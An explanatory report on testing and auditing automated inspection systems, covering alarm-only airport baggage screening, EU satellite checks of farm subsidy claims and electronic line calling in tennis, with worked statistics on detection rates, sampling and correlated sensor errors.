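Canada and the United States are still testing alarm-only review. Canada's screening authority, CATSA, is trying it at a test facility and wants to move to a trial at an airport, according to its report *Beyond the Checkpoint* (2026). The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used SeeTrue's alarm-only software at Nashville's airport as part of a field assessment, according to the company's June announcement.

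### Officers, rare weapons and imperfect alarms

People are poor at finding things they almost never see, so the case for automation is stronger than the table of invented values might suggest. In an experiment published in 2005 by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searched for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

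Trained officers also miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare. In 2013, Wolfe and other colleagues reported on 125 newly trained TSA officers who searched simulated bags as part of their final evaluation. In the first three rounds, at most 5% of bags contained a threat, and the officers received no feedback. In the fourth, half the bags contained a threat, and the officers received feedback after each bag. Threats were rare again in the last round. The officers detected a larger share of threats in the fourth round than in the first three, and they also did better in the last round than in the first three. Practice may explain part of that last improvement, but a round of frequent threats with feedback seems to help.

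Alarm-only screening also makes threats more common in the images officers see. If the software flags 90% of threats and 5% of all bags, a threat is 18 times as common among flagged images as among all images. If one bag in 100,000 contained a serious threat, about one flagged image in 5,600 would show one. Threats would still be far rarer than in Wolfe's experiments, and an officer who has dismissed thousands of false alarms may also dismiss a real threat.

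One remedy is to let the machine decide instead of the officer. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on explosives detection with officers from two international airports. The experiments compared officers without automation, officers who saw the machine's alarms and decided for themselves, and a system in which the machine's decision was final. Automatic decisions produced the best detection but slightly more false alarms. Officers with less than a year's experience benefited most from automation.

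European rules now partly follow this approach. An explosives alarm on newer equipment leads to another screening method, whatever the officer thinks of the image. But officers only have to resolve an APIDS alarm to their own satisfaction, so they can still clear a bag that the system correctly flagged for a weapon.

Misleading cues from explosives detection also reduced officers' performance in a study that CASRA's *News & Newsletter* highlighted in December 2025. ICAO warns of over-reliance on the boxes that mark suspicious objects. An officer may check the boxed object, find it harmless and pay little attention to the rest of the bag. At an alarm-only checkpoint, every image the officer sees has a flagged object that can draw attention away from the rest of the bag.

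### Fictional weapons and undercover teams

Airports have long used threat image projection to test officers during normal work. The system inserts a pre-recorded image of a weapon or bomb into 1% to 4% of bag images. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was fictional. The share of fictional threats found gives a detection rate for the officer, and the regular practice may also counter the tendency to miss targets that rarely appear.

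Showing officers a fictional weapon does not measure the software's detection rate. The weapon never passes through the scanner, and the officer can see it even if the software does not find it. At an alarm-only checkpoint, the system has to show the image as though there had been an alarm, which measures *r*, the officer's response, but not *a*.

Alarm-only screening also leaves fewer chances to test each officer. When fictional threats appear in 2% of images, an officer who views 1,000 images sees about 20 threats. If the officer finds 18, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is already wide, from 68% to 99%. If the software flags only 5% of those 1,000 bags, the officer sees 50 images and perhaps one fictional threat. To compensate, the airport would have to insert fictional threats more often or combine results over a much longer period.

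In covert testing, a government tester carries a real or imitation threat through a working checkpoint without the staff knowing. This is a blind known-defect trial of the entire pipeline, from the scanner and the software to the officer and any search that follows. It is also a form of red teaming.

The best-known results came from the United States, where ABC News reported in June 2015 that undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had got past checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. The checkpoints stopped about 4% of the attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 12%. In 2017, the inspector general again reported weaknesses in officers' performance, equipment and procedures but kept the figures classified. ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80%.

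The 95% and 80% failure rates come from covert tests in which testers deliberately tried to get a threat through American checkpoints. They do not measure the share of all passengers' weapons that checkpoints missed, because most people with a forbidden item have forgotten that it is in the bag. The inspector general, John Roth, told Congress in 2015 that the testers were auditors from his office without any special knowledge or training. Covert tests are closer to the deliberate attack that worries governments most, but a failure rate measured with one team and one set of items may not hold for a trained attacker.

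The tests also took place before alarm-only screening, so they provide a human baseline but do not measure how APIDS performs. That baseline is worryingly low, and a defender of automation could reasonably argue that software does not have to be very good to improve on it. But supporting that argument would require the same kind of team to test both arrangements with the same items, because laboratory certification results are not comparable with covert test results.

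A known weakness may go unfixed. In 2019, the US Government Accountability Office reported that TSA had put nine vulnerabilities from covert tests into its formal process for resolving them, and that none had been resolved through it by September 2018. An auditor should therefore ask when each weakness was found, when it was repaired and what a repeat test showed.

### The items an adversary would choose

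As in the nuclear trials, detecting all 29 items in a laboratory test supports a detection probability of at least 90%, but only for the set from which the test centre drew the items at random. The calculation does not apply when a passenger chooses an item because the system is likely to miss it.

Suppose there are ten kinds of weapon. The software detects nine of them 97% of the time and the tenth only 27% of the time, for an average of 90%. An attacker who picks a kind at random has a 90% chance of being detected, but one who knows to bring the tenth kind has only a 27% chance. If there is an even chance that the attacker knows this, and they otherwise pick at random, the overall chance of detection is 58.5%.

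The example shows that secrecy is valuable, because the checkpoint is much safer when the adversary has to guess. As with the fibre in vial J, a separate minimum for each kind would reveal the weak spot, but only if the test included the tenth kind. ECAC examines results by category for several other types of equipment, but an outsider cannot learn which minimums apply to APIDS.

A minimum does not help with an eleventh kind that nobody thought to include. ENIQ faces the same limit in nuclear inspection, where the defects are cracks, but at an airport somebody might deliberately look for the gap in a qualification. Officers miss many items, but they do not all miss the same ones. Checkpoints that use the same version would all share the gap, which is a common-cause failure, in which one weakness defeats many supposedly separate checks.

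An airport could still send officers a random share of the bags the software cleared. In the earlier table, checking 10% of them would raise detection of the second item only from 19% to about 24%, a small gain for the work involved. The checks would be more useful as evidence, because any weapon an officer found would be a confirmed miss by the software. Adding hand searches would reveal some weapons that are hard to see on the screen.

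### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Publishing the test items and detection rates would help people choose a weapon that the software is likely to miss. Manufacturers who knew every test item could also make software that recognised those items and little else, and a pass would then be nearly useless as evidence that the software detects other threats. Keeping this information secret is sensible, and independent test centres make the result easier to trust.

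But secrecy also hides ordinary mistakes in testing. An outside statistician cannot check whether the test had enough items, whether they resembled current threats or whether a high average hid poor results in one category. The public list includes only passes, so it does not show how many attempts each product needed. Repeated attempts raise the chance of a lucky pass, just as extending a nuclear flaw-detection trial does.

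Some of this could be public without helping an attacker. ECAC could publish the number of attempts before a pass, the year it last revised the threat list, and whether each category has its own minimum. Auditors with security clearance could examine the rest and publish their conclusions. Governments could also release covert-test results once they had fixed the weaknesses.

The 2015 leak is an argument for doing so. Within days of the ABC News report, the homeland security secretary reassigned the acting head of TSA and ordered new training for its officers. The inspector general's findings had been available inside the government before the report, so public attention probably sped up the response. Potential attackers also learned from the leak that checkpoints were weak, but not which items would get through.

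## Satellite checks on European farm payments: re-checking a sample of results

European Union countries use software to decide from satellite data whether fields qualify for subsidies. Each year, the authorities must re-check a representative sample of fields, including some that the software approved. An airport could similarly measure what its software misses by having officers check a random share of the bags it clears. Re-checking a sample is the most direct way to measure misses during normal operation, provided that they are common enough to appear in the sample.

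### Paying by the hectare

Area-based aid makes up almost 80% of EU funding for agriculture and rural development, according to EU Reporter. Farmers receive basic income support for each eligible hectare and can earn more through eco-schemes, which reward environmentally friendly practices. In 2024, 47% of farmers took part in eco-schemes, on 58% of the EU's farmland, according to Agence Europe's *Positive report from European Commission on delivery model for 2023-2027 CAP*.

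Paying agencies, which pay out the money, used to check only a sample of claims. Farming News' *EU Auditors look at new imaging technologies for monitoring the CAP* reports about 900,000 on-the-spot checks a year, covering about 5% of applicants. Inspectors visited the farm or studied satellite images from one or two dates, according to EuroGeographics' *Quality of Sentinel images for CAP monitoring* (2023), and farmers often thought the checks were unfair and the penalties excessive.

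Inspecting only a sample of farms left most violations undiscovered. Even a perfect inspector who checks a random 5% of farms finds only about 5% of the violations. The main argument for automating these checks is that a satellite system that examines every field could find far more violations, even if it made many more mistakes per field.

The first agency to switch to satellite checks began in May 2018 in the Italian province of Foggia, according to Agence Europe's *Better use must be made of new technologies to monitor climate-related requirements*. The European Court of Auditors' *Using new imaging technologies to monitor the Common Agricultural Policy* (2020) reports that 15 agencies in five countries were using the new satellite data by 2019. The farm policy that started in 2023 made monitoring a general obligation, although countries could wait until 2024 to have a fully working system.

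### From pixels to a decision

The agency fills in part of the claim form from its register of farmland. The farmer then marks each parcel on a digital map and states what grows there and which payments the claim covers. During the season, software collects data on each parcel from the EU's Sentinel satellites and compares them with the data expected if the claim is correct.

Sentinel-2 carries an optical camera. Healthy leaves absorb red light and strongly reflect near-infrared light, so a common measure of vegetation is

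NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

A dense meadow that reflects 45% of near-infrared light and 5% of red light has an NDVI of 0.80. If mowing changes those figures to 30% and 12%, the NDVI drops to 0.43. Maize, wheat and grass each produce a different NDVI curve over the year, and ploughing or harvesting causes a sudden change. Agriland, an Irish farming news site, lists tillage, harvest and mowing among the activities the software can monitor on individual parcels.

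Sentinel-1 uses radar, which works through cloud and at night. Its signal depends on the structure and moisture of plants and soil, so it can reveal mowing or ploughing, though rain can produce a similar change.

Anyone can download, for free, the Sentinel images that a paying agency relied on. This gives outside auditors an advantage they lack with railroads and airports, which control the raw data from their own machines. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service, has also published code that shows how an agency can process the images. An auditor who also had the parcel boundaries and the farmers' claims could repeat much of the analysis.

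### When the images cannot decide

Each Sentinel-2 pixel covers 10 by 10 metres, and a pixel on the edge of a field mixes the crop with a hedge or the neighbour's land. If the software ignores everything within 10 metres of the boundary, a square one-hectare field still has a usable area of 64 pixels, but a strip of the same area, 20 metres wide and 500 metres long, has none. The European Commission's technical guidance therefore includes a test of how a parcel's area and shape affect monitoring.

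Cloud can hide a short event. If a meadow looks mown for ten days and the satellite passes every five, there are two chances to see it. If 60% of passes are cloudy, the chance that cloud hides both is 36%. The real chance is higher, because cloudy days tend to come together. EUSPA, the EU's space programme agency, also lists snow, mixed vegetation and land near forests or hedges as problems.

In such cases the correct result is "inconclusive". The agency can then ask for a geotagged photo, which records where and when it was taken, or send an inspector. Vial inspection machines similarly send uncertain cases to a grey channel.

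Inconclusive results have to remain a separate category in the statistics. Suppose a system clears 8,000 of 10,000 parcels, flags 500 and cannot decide on 1,500. If 80 of the cleared parcels and 150 of the undecided ones break the rules, the error rate among cleared parcels is 1%. But if the agency pays for the undecided parcels without further checks, it wrongly pays for 230 of 9,500 parcels, or 2.4%, and most of those errors are undecided cases. The developers could lower the 1% further by having the software decide only the easiest cases.

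An auditor should therefore ask what share of parcels had inconclusive results and what happened to them. Follow-up costs money, and when the European Court of Auditors (2020) reviewed the system, the Commission was already looking for ways to reduce the number of parcels that needed follow-up. Better images or software can reduce that number, but so can a rule that counts inconclusive results as compliant.

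### The yearly re-check, step by step

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/149* (2026) sets the current rules for the quality assessment. The member state first draws a representative sample of parcels, which must cover every area-based payment with at least one "monitorable" condition, broadly one that the authorities can check remotely. The regulation sets no sample size, but the member state must follow a common EU method. Fasbender, Devos and Lemajic's *Analysis of the sampling representativeness for the Land Parcel Identification System* (2017), a separate JRC report, addresses the difficulty of drawing a nationally representative sample for the farmland register.

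The member state then establishes the reference answer for every monitorable condition on each parcel. It uses conclusive images from the same calendar year and sends someone to the field when needed. If the original decision relied on a geotagged photo, a person may just re-examine the photo, provided it is conclusive.

Next, the member state counts the errors caused by wrong decisions, in hectares. It also measures the claimed area on the same sample to avoid counting the same land twice. Suppose a farmer claims 10 hectares, of which only 9 are eligible, and has also broken a condition that applies to the whole field. The error is 10 hectares, not 11.

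The assessment also covers the number of parcels on which the monitoring found a violation, and the number that still failed the conditions after the last date for amending a claim. The two can differ because farmers may correct a claim after a warning. These corrections prevent many wrong payments, but the software can warn farmers only about violations it has found, so the errors left at the end of the season will tend to be the ones it missed. The member state must also check that its records show whether each amendment followed a warning, so that an auditor can separate those amendments from the rest.

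The report is due by 15 February of the following year. If it reveals deficiencies, the member state must propose remedies. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/148* (2026), the European Commission may request an action plan if progress on those remedies is too slow. It must request one if the same serious deficiencies appear in a second consecutive year without improvement.

### What six errors in 300 parcels show

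Suppose an assessor re-checks 300 parcels chosen at random from those the software cleared, and finds that 6 break the rules. The estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. A sample four times as large with the same error rate would narrow the interval to between 1.3% and 3.0%.

A system that wrongly clears only 2% of the parcels it passes can still miss a large share of violations. Suppose it monitors a million parcels and flags 50,000, of which 40,000 are correctly flagged. If 2% of the 950,000 cleared parcels were wrongly cleared, the system missed another 19,000 violations and detected 40,000 out of 59,000, or 68%. Given the interval for the error rate, the true figure could be anywhere from about 49% to 85%. Checking only the alarms, as the American railway waiver requires, would reveal none of the 19,000 misses.

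These figures would still be a large improvement on inspecting 5% of farms. But they are averages, and the regulation requires results for each type of payment. If the 300 parcels cover 30 types equally, each type has 10 parcels. Even if all 10 results are correct, the error rate for that type could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

Counting in hectares makes a small sample even less reliable. Suppose the 300 parcels cover 1,200 hectares, and five of the six wrong parcels measure half a hectare each while the sixth measures 45.5 hectares. The error is then 4% of the area, but without the large parcel it would be about 0.2%. The interval above applies to the share of parcels, so the assessor needs a separate calculation for hectares that accounts for differences in parcel size.

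The same method fails when violations are as rare as the missed defects in the weld example, about one in 196,000 cleared items. A sample of 300 would have a 0.15% chance of including a defective item. If the sample had none, the plant could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% of cleared items were defective, a limit about 2,000 times the true rate. The plant might also have to cut open every weld in the sample, while an assessor can often check a field from a desk. Mistakes in farm payments are also easier to tolerate, because an agency can ask for the money back.

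### A sharper picture is not always a better answer

Re-inspection is reliable only if the reference answer is. A sharp aerial photograph works well for measuring a field or finding a shed in it, but may be useless for deciding whether the farmer mowed before 15 June. EU Reporter notes that the older images usually had very high resolution but, before 2017, were not available often enough to verify activities throughout the year. A site visit can have the same weakness. The regulation allows visits at any time of year, and an inspector who arrives in October will find little trace of what happened in June.

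For conditions that depend on timing, the frequent but blurry Sentinel images may be the best evidence available. An assessor who re-examines the same images can find where the software misread them, but not where the images themselves were misleading. Similarly, if a farmer's geotagged photo shows the wrong end of a field, the software and the person who re-examines the photo will probably make the same mistake.

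Assouline, Loudjani and colleagues (2026), who work at the Commission, describe another check, which compares farmers' declarations with a separate Copernicus map of land cover to find parcels that need closer verification. The map comes from outside the paying agency, so it is useful for catching the agency's software errors. It is less useful when the spring is cloudy, because their method also relies on Sentinel-2 images, which clouds can obscure.

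### Conditions that no satellite can see

Some eco-schemes pay farmers not to use pesticides. EUSPA says it is difficult to monitor the absence of pesticides, the species that grow in a meadow, and the meadow's value for wildlife. A satellite can show that a meadow is green without showing whether it contains orchids or only ryegrass.

The yearly assessment used to cover such conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1172* (2022) required member states to check them whether or not the satellites could. The 2026 rules narrow this considerably:

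| | 2022 rules | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions checked | All eligibility conditions | Monitorable conditions only |
| Payments in the sample | All area-based payments | Those with at least one monitorable condition |
| Reference answer | Site visits or images | Images, with site visits when needed |

The Commission made the change to reduce farm visits and the burden on farmers. This is a reasonable aim, because checking a parcel for pesticides is slow and expensive, and the old assessment counted errors that better satellite software could not have prevented. But the change also affects what the published error rate means. Suppose a payment requires late mowing and no pesticides, and that of 300 parcels in the sample, 6 break the mowing rule and 30 others break the pesticide rule. The share of parcels that fail would drop from 12% under the old assessment to 2% under the new one,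 with no change on the farms.

The EU relaxed other checks at the same time. The *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lets member states stop on-the-spot checks where the monitoring system covers the eligibility conditions. The introduction to the law limits this to the monitored conditions, so inspectors should still check for pesticides. The operative article is less precise about payments that combine conditions a satellite can see with conditions it cannot. An auditor should ask how each country applies the article, because a payment could escape inspection even when a satellite can see only one of its conditions.

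Farmers also no longer have to enter their pesticide use in the claim. The Brussels Times' *EU streamlines farm rules, promising €215m savings for agriculture* reports that they must still keep separate records under other EU rules. The change avoids duplicate paperwork, but an assessor who wants to compare pesticide use with the claim now has to obtain those records.

Over time, governments may come to prefer practices that are easy to monitor. A European Commission report on farm schemes for 2028–2034 advises countries to balance environmental effectiveness with simplification and ease of monitoring. A scheme that nobody can check invites false claims, so ease of monitoring deserves some weight. But paying farmers to follow a mowing date because satellites can check it makes sense only if the date helps the birds or flowers the scheme is meant to protect.

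### The agency marks its own work

The law makes member states responsible for assessing their own systems. The paying agency that runs the monitoring may therefore also choose the sample, judge the images and report the errors. This has practical advantages, since its staff know the local crops and have all the records. But every error they find creates work for them and may bring a request for an action plan. They could report fewer errors without falsifying anything, by resolving doubtful cases in favour of the original decision.

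Outside certification bodies examine the agencies' work every year, and the Commission reviews their opinions and carries out its own audits. However, the Commission no longer calculates a percentage of spending at risk of error for these farm plans. According to one of its annual reports, it sorts the spending into low, medium and high risk, based on audits of the systems in each country. The quality assessments therefore provide figures that the Commission's risk categories do not.

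The same 2025 law abolished a yearly procedure in which the Commission compared a country's spending with its reported results, such as the number of hectares supported, and could reduce its funding if the two did not match. The Commission considered the procedure too burdensome and relies on its remaining audits to check the same things. An error in the reported hectares can still have consequences.

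Auditors have found such reliance on national authorities risky elsewhere. In The Brussels Times' *Annual audit of errors in EU spending starts discharge procedure*, an EU auditor discussing the pandemic recovery fund and the EU's next long-term budget warns against a "self-declaration model" in which member states confirm their own compliance without independent checks. Farm payments have more outside checks, but his concern applies to any assessment that nobody repeats.

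Repeating part of the agency's check would cost little. If an agency reported 6 errors among 300 parcels when there were 12, an outside body that re-examined 60 of the 300, chosen at random, would have a 74% chance of including at least one of the 6 unreported errors. The outside assessors should not know what the software or the agency decided, and they should draw the original sample themselves so that the agency cannot favour easy parcels.

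Publishing the assessments would also help. The regulation requires member states to send their reports to the Commission but not to publish them. Agence Europe reports that the Commission considers the monitoring system a success in one respect, because every country has introduced it, which makes it possible to verify conditions without visiting farms. This shows that countries have adopted the system, but outsiders would need the error rates to judge its accuracy.

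The reports on 2026 are due by 15 February 2027 and must list every condition that the monitoring covers, with the data used for each. If one country treats a mowing date as monitorable and its neighbour does not, the neighbour can ignore errors that the first country has to count, and the neighbour's system may look more accurate for that reason alone.

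## Tennis line calling: many cameras combined into one decision

Top tennis tournaments now leave line calls to cameras. A farm agency can wait days for another satellite pass, but a tennis system has to combine many views of a fast ball and call "out" in about 0.15 seconds. Using many sensors usually makes the decision more reliable, but sensors that share a weakness can all be wrong at once. The system also fails if someone has switched off the tracking, however good the cameras are.

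Wimbledon replaced its line judges with live electronic calling in 2025. For the previous 18 years, players could challenge a human call and have the camera system review it. The change left the French Open as the only Grand Slam tournament with line judges (Lethbridge Herald, 2025). Wimbledon's tournament director said live electronic calling had also become mandatory across the men's ATP tour (TNW, 2025). RNZ (2025) reported that Wimbledon's system used more than 450 cameras on 18 courts, or about 25 per court.

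### From pixels to a bounce mark

The *Player Analysis Technology Approval Certificate* (2025) from the International Tennis Federation (ITF), the sport's world governing body, describes a much smaller system with eight cameras, four servers to process the images and two workstations to make the calls.

Software finds the pixels in each image that show the ball. One camera gives only the ball's direction, so the ball could be anywhere along a line from the lens through those pixels. A second camera gives another line, and the ball should be where the two cross. But every camera has some error, so the lines narrowly miss each other, and the software looks for the point that best fits all the views. It repeats this for successive frames and fits a path through the points.

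The software has to estimate the ball's path between camera frames. *You cannot be serious!* (Collins and Evans, 2008), a study of Hawk-Eye, the best-known system, puts the fastest serves at 150 mph. At 120 frames per second, a rate Collins and Evans took from a cricket website and could not confirm, such a ball would travel about 56 cm between frames. The ball touches the ground for less than a hundredth of a second, so a camera may barely record the bounce. The software therefore calculates where the path meets the ground, and it has to allow for the ball flattening and sliding, which changes the area it touches.

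Finally, the software compares this predicted mark with a digital model of the court and plays an "out" call if the mark misses the line. The Conversation's *A Hawk-Eye for detail* criticises this as a "secondary" measurement, because the system locates the ball in space instead of measuring it directly against the painted line. If the model puts the baseline 3 mm too far back, every call on that line has a 3 mm error, however many cameras follow the ball.

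### The mathematics of combining sensors

Suppose *n* cameras each estimate the ball's position, with a typical error (standard deviation) of *σ*. The correlation *ρ* describes how far their errors go together. It is 0 if one camera's error is no guide to another's, and 1 if all of them always make the same error. The variance of the average is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

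(*nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρσ*²)/*n*² = *σ*²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

The square root gives the typical error of the combined estimate. With a 10 mm error per camera, the results are:

| Cameras | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 mm | 10 mm |
| 2 | 7.1 mm | 8.1 mm |
| 10 | 3.2 mm | 6.1 mm |
| 25 | 2.0 mm | 5.7 mm |
| 100 | 1.0 mm | 5.5 mm |

If the cameras' errors have a correlation of 0.3, ten cameras reduce the error less than three independent ones would, and no number of cameras can bring it below about 5.5 mm. Real software gives more weight to cameras with a better view, which helps with poor individual readings but not with an error that all the cameras share.

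The same thing happens when sensors only report whether they have found a defect. If two detectors each miss a share *q* of defects, the share that both miss is

*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

If two detectors each miss 10% of defects, both will miss the same defect 1% of the time if their misses are independent, but 3.7% of the time if their misses have a correlation of 0.3. With that correlation, an engineer who multiplied the two miss rates would expect 10 joint misses in 1,000 defects instead of 37.

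Testing each detector alone cannot show whether both miss the same defects. Each misses 100 of the 1,000 defects, but the number missed by both could be anything from 0 to 100. To find that number, the tester has to run both detectors on the same defects and record which ones each misses. This takes a large trial. If the true joint miss rate were 3.7%, a trial with 100 defects would still show one joint miss or none about 11% of the time, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the detectors' misses are independent.

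These figures assume that an alarm from either detector is enough. In some systems, one sensor's detections determine where another is pointed, as when one satellite cues a second, so the second sensor never examines what the first one misses.

The harm a failed camera does depends on how it fails. If one of ten cameras stops working and the software leaves it out, the combined error at a correlation of 0.3 rises only from 6.08 to 6.15 mm. If somebody knocks that camera and it keeps sending readings 50 mm off, a simple average shifts by 5 mm. Good software would detect that the camera's readings differ from those of the other nine and exclude them. But if low sun caused the same error in six cameras, the software might discard the four that were right.

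### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether using software from different developers avoids shared errors. Working without discussing it with each other, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a version of the same program. The program read simulated radar reflections and determined whether they came from a threat that called for an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

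Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests. But on some tests, as many as eight programs failed together. If failures were independent, eight programs would fail on the same test in only about one in 5,000 experiments of this size, even if every program failed 1% of the tests, which is more than any of them did. Ganssle, a writer on embedded software, quotes the researchers' conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

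The students had not copied one another's mistakes. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar, and people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts. Two companies' ball trackers could likewise both struggle when a player's body hides the bounce, even if the companies had never shared code.

Supporters of the multi-version approach criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misstated their work. The experiment rules out multiplying the failure rates without measuring how often the versions fail together. A second program is still useful, because a joint miss rate of 3.7% is much better than 10%. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents, using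 23 models, and reports that combining versions improved reliability on average.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs in extremely reliable systems fail independently. To show with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs, a tester would need about three billion runs without a joint failure.

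### How the sport tests its systems

ITF has had a test protocol since 2003. Its current rules, *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026), set three levels. Gold systems are for the top international events, and ITF's *Classified Electronic Line Calling Systems* names four of them, all approved for live calls on hard courts, grass and clay. The levels differ widely in what they demand:

| | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
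|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calls within 25 mm of the line's outer edge | 100%, with a 5 mm tolerance | 80% | 65% to 75%, depending on the line |
| Correct calls 25 to 100 mm from the edge | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Missed or wrong live calls allowed | 1 in 12 hours | 1 in 6 hours | 1 in 4 hours |

In the accuracy test, a cannon usually fires balls from a few metres away at a spot near a line. Testers need ten valid bounces at each of at least five places on the court. A calibrated high-speed camera provides the reference measurement to the nearest millimetre. A Gold system's average error must not exceed 5 mm on any line, and no single error may exceed 10 mm. The system may therefore call a ball in when it was 4 mm out, as long as its measurement is off by no more than 10 mm.

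A Gold system undergoes this test at least three times on hard courts, for a total of at least 150 bounces. By the binomial rule used for nuclear flaws, a perfect score would show with 95% confidence that the system gets at least 98% of such calls right. But balls fired from a cannon onto an empty court are easier to call than balls hit by two players in a rally. The system must therefore also operate during practice matches, then run in the background of a tournament, and finally make real calls with line judges standing by. This sequence combines known-defect trials with field comparisons, each of which has gaps.

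The spot check that follows is weaker than it looks. Before a tournament, a review official can have the vendor take 30 shots at three places. With *a* as the average error in millimetres, *b* as the number of errors above 10 mm and *c* as the number of wrong calls outside the tolerance, the score is

10(*a* + *b* + *c*)/√*n*

A score below 10 passes. Otherwise the vendor takes at least ten more shots and the official recalculates the score. Because the score is divided by √*n*, it falls as shots are added even if the average error stays the same. A system with an average error of 6 mm and no large errors or wrong calls would score 11.0 after 30 shots and 9.5 after 40. It would pass because the test was longer, even though its average error is above the 5 mm that ITF allows when it first classifies a system.

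The human baseline is also uncertain. TNW cites a study in which line judges were wrong in 27% of the calls that Hawk-Eye reviewed. Players mostly challenge doubtful calls, so the judges' error rate over all calls was certainly lower. The study also used Hawk-Eye as the reference, so any mistake by Hawk-Eye counted against the judge. Hawk-Eye is very probably better than people on close balls, but the 27% figure does not show by how much.

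### In by one millimetre

In the 2007 Wimbledon final, Rafael Nadal hit a ball that Roger Federer and the umpire both saw land behind the baseline. Nadal challenged the call, and the Hawk-Eye graphic showed the ball touching the line by 1 mm. Federer asked the umpire to turn the machine off.

Collins and Evans, two sociologists at Cardiff University, object to the graphic more than to the machine, because the graphic shows the most likely result of a calculation but looks like a recording. Hawk-Eye's website gave an average error of 3.6 mm but not how the errors were distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation is about 4.5 mm, and about one measurement in 20 is off by more than 9 mm.

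The same assumption gives a rough idea of how uncertain close calls are, although the graphic presents them all as equally certain. If Hawk-Eye has no consistent bias, and the ball was equally likely beforehand to land anywhere near the edge, a ball shown 1 mm in has about a 41% chance of really having been out. The chance falls to 13% at 5 mm and to about 1% at 10 mm.

Collins and Evans also doubt that "in by 1 mm" means anything at Wimbledon, where the lines are paint on grass and the balls are furry. They propose drawing an error circle around the mark or giving a confidence level with each call. When confidence is too low, the players could replay the point.

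In *Professors Say Public Needs to Know Sports Dispute Technology Not Perfect* (Lippe and Kerschbaumer, 2008), Hawk-Eye's managing director, Paul Hawkins, replied that the company did not claim to get every call right and that no system could be free of error. He called the professors' questions about accuracy "simply poor journalism" because they had relied largely on published material. Stuart Miller of the ITF agreed that every device has some error but was not convinced that tennis should be used to teach the public about it.

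Hawkins has a point about the numbers, because the normal distribution was a guess. Collins and Evans had said so, and that they could get little information from the company. But neither reply justifies showing an uncertain measurement as certain. Hawk-Eye conceded in its own analysis of the Federer call that the ball was likely 1 mm in, but that it could not prove this conclusively.

The machine can be right even when people see the ball differently. A fast ball can touch the line, skid and rise well beyond it, so everyone sees it as out. Marks on the court can also mislead. In Dubai in 2007, Hawk-Eye called a ball in, but Nadal, his opponent and the umpire all believed it was out, and Nadal pointed to a mark outside the line. The ITF explains that on a hard court the ball may not start to leave a mark until some time after it first touches the ground, so the mark can be smaller than the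 area of contact.

Sport can settle such cases with a rule. If a ball counts as in whenever Hawk-Eye shows it in, both players face the same rule and the remaining error is just luck. Cricket leaves close decisions with the umpire by letting the original call stand inside a margin of error. In a second paper, listed on Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate*, Collins and Evans argue that cricket therefore uses the technology well and tennis uses it badly. It would now be hard for tennis to copy cricket, because without line judges there is usually no original human call.

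A nuclear plant, unlike a tennis tournament, cannot settle a doubtful measurement by rule, because a rule does not change the condition of the weld. If software measures a crack as 3.9 mm deep and the limit is 4 mm, the inspector needs to know whether the typical error is 0.01 mm or 1 mm. An auditor should ask for the measurement and its uncertainty as well as the pass or fail result.

### One game on Centre Court

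On 6 July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was serving to Sonay Kartal in the fourth round at Wimbledon when Kartal hit a backhand long, but no call came. Pavlyuchenkova stopped, and the umpire, Nico Helwerth, halted play, telephoned from his chair, and then had the point replayed. Kartal won the replayed point and then the game, taking a 5–4 lead in the first set, though she lost the match. BBC's *'Human error'* reports that Pavlyuchenkova said the game had been "stolen" from her.

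The All England Club, which runs Wimbledon, at first said the system had been off for that one point. It then found that operators had mistakenly switched off tracking on part of the server's side of the court for the whole game. The system had missed three calls. GB News' *Wimbledon issue apology after astonishing electronic fault* reports that Helwerth had made the first two himself, without knowing the system was off.

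The club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, said the system had been "working optimally" and blamed human error, according to Ahram Online's *Wimbledon blames 'human error' for embarrassing line-calling glitch* (2025). Nobody had told the umpire that the ball tracking had been deactivated. A spokesperson added that the club still had full confidence in the tracking's accuracy. That confidence may well have been justified, but the tracking's accuracy didn't matter while it was off.

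The club apologised to both players and removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking manually. Sky Sports quotes the club as saying that the error "cannot now be repeated". The change removes one cause, but a power failure, a software crash or a broken cable could still stop the tracking, and the umpire would still need to know. *Fault or future* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the opposite failure at the same tournament, a "fault" call in the middle of a rally, which again led to a replay.

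### When silence means "in"

A live line-calling system makes a sound when the ball is out and stays silent when it is in. A system that is off is also silent, so players and the umpire hear the same thing as if every ball were in. Most inspection systems share this design, so a crack detector with a dead sensor, for example, raises no alarms.

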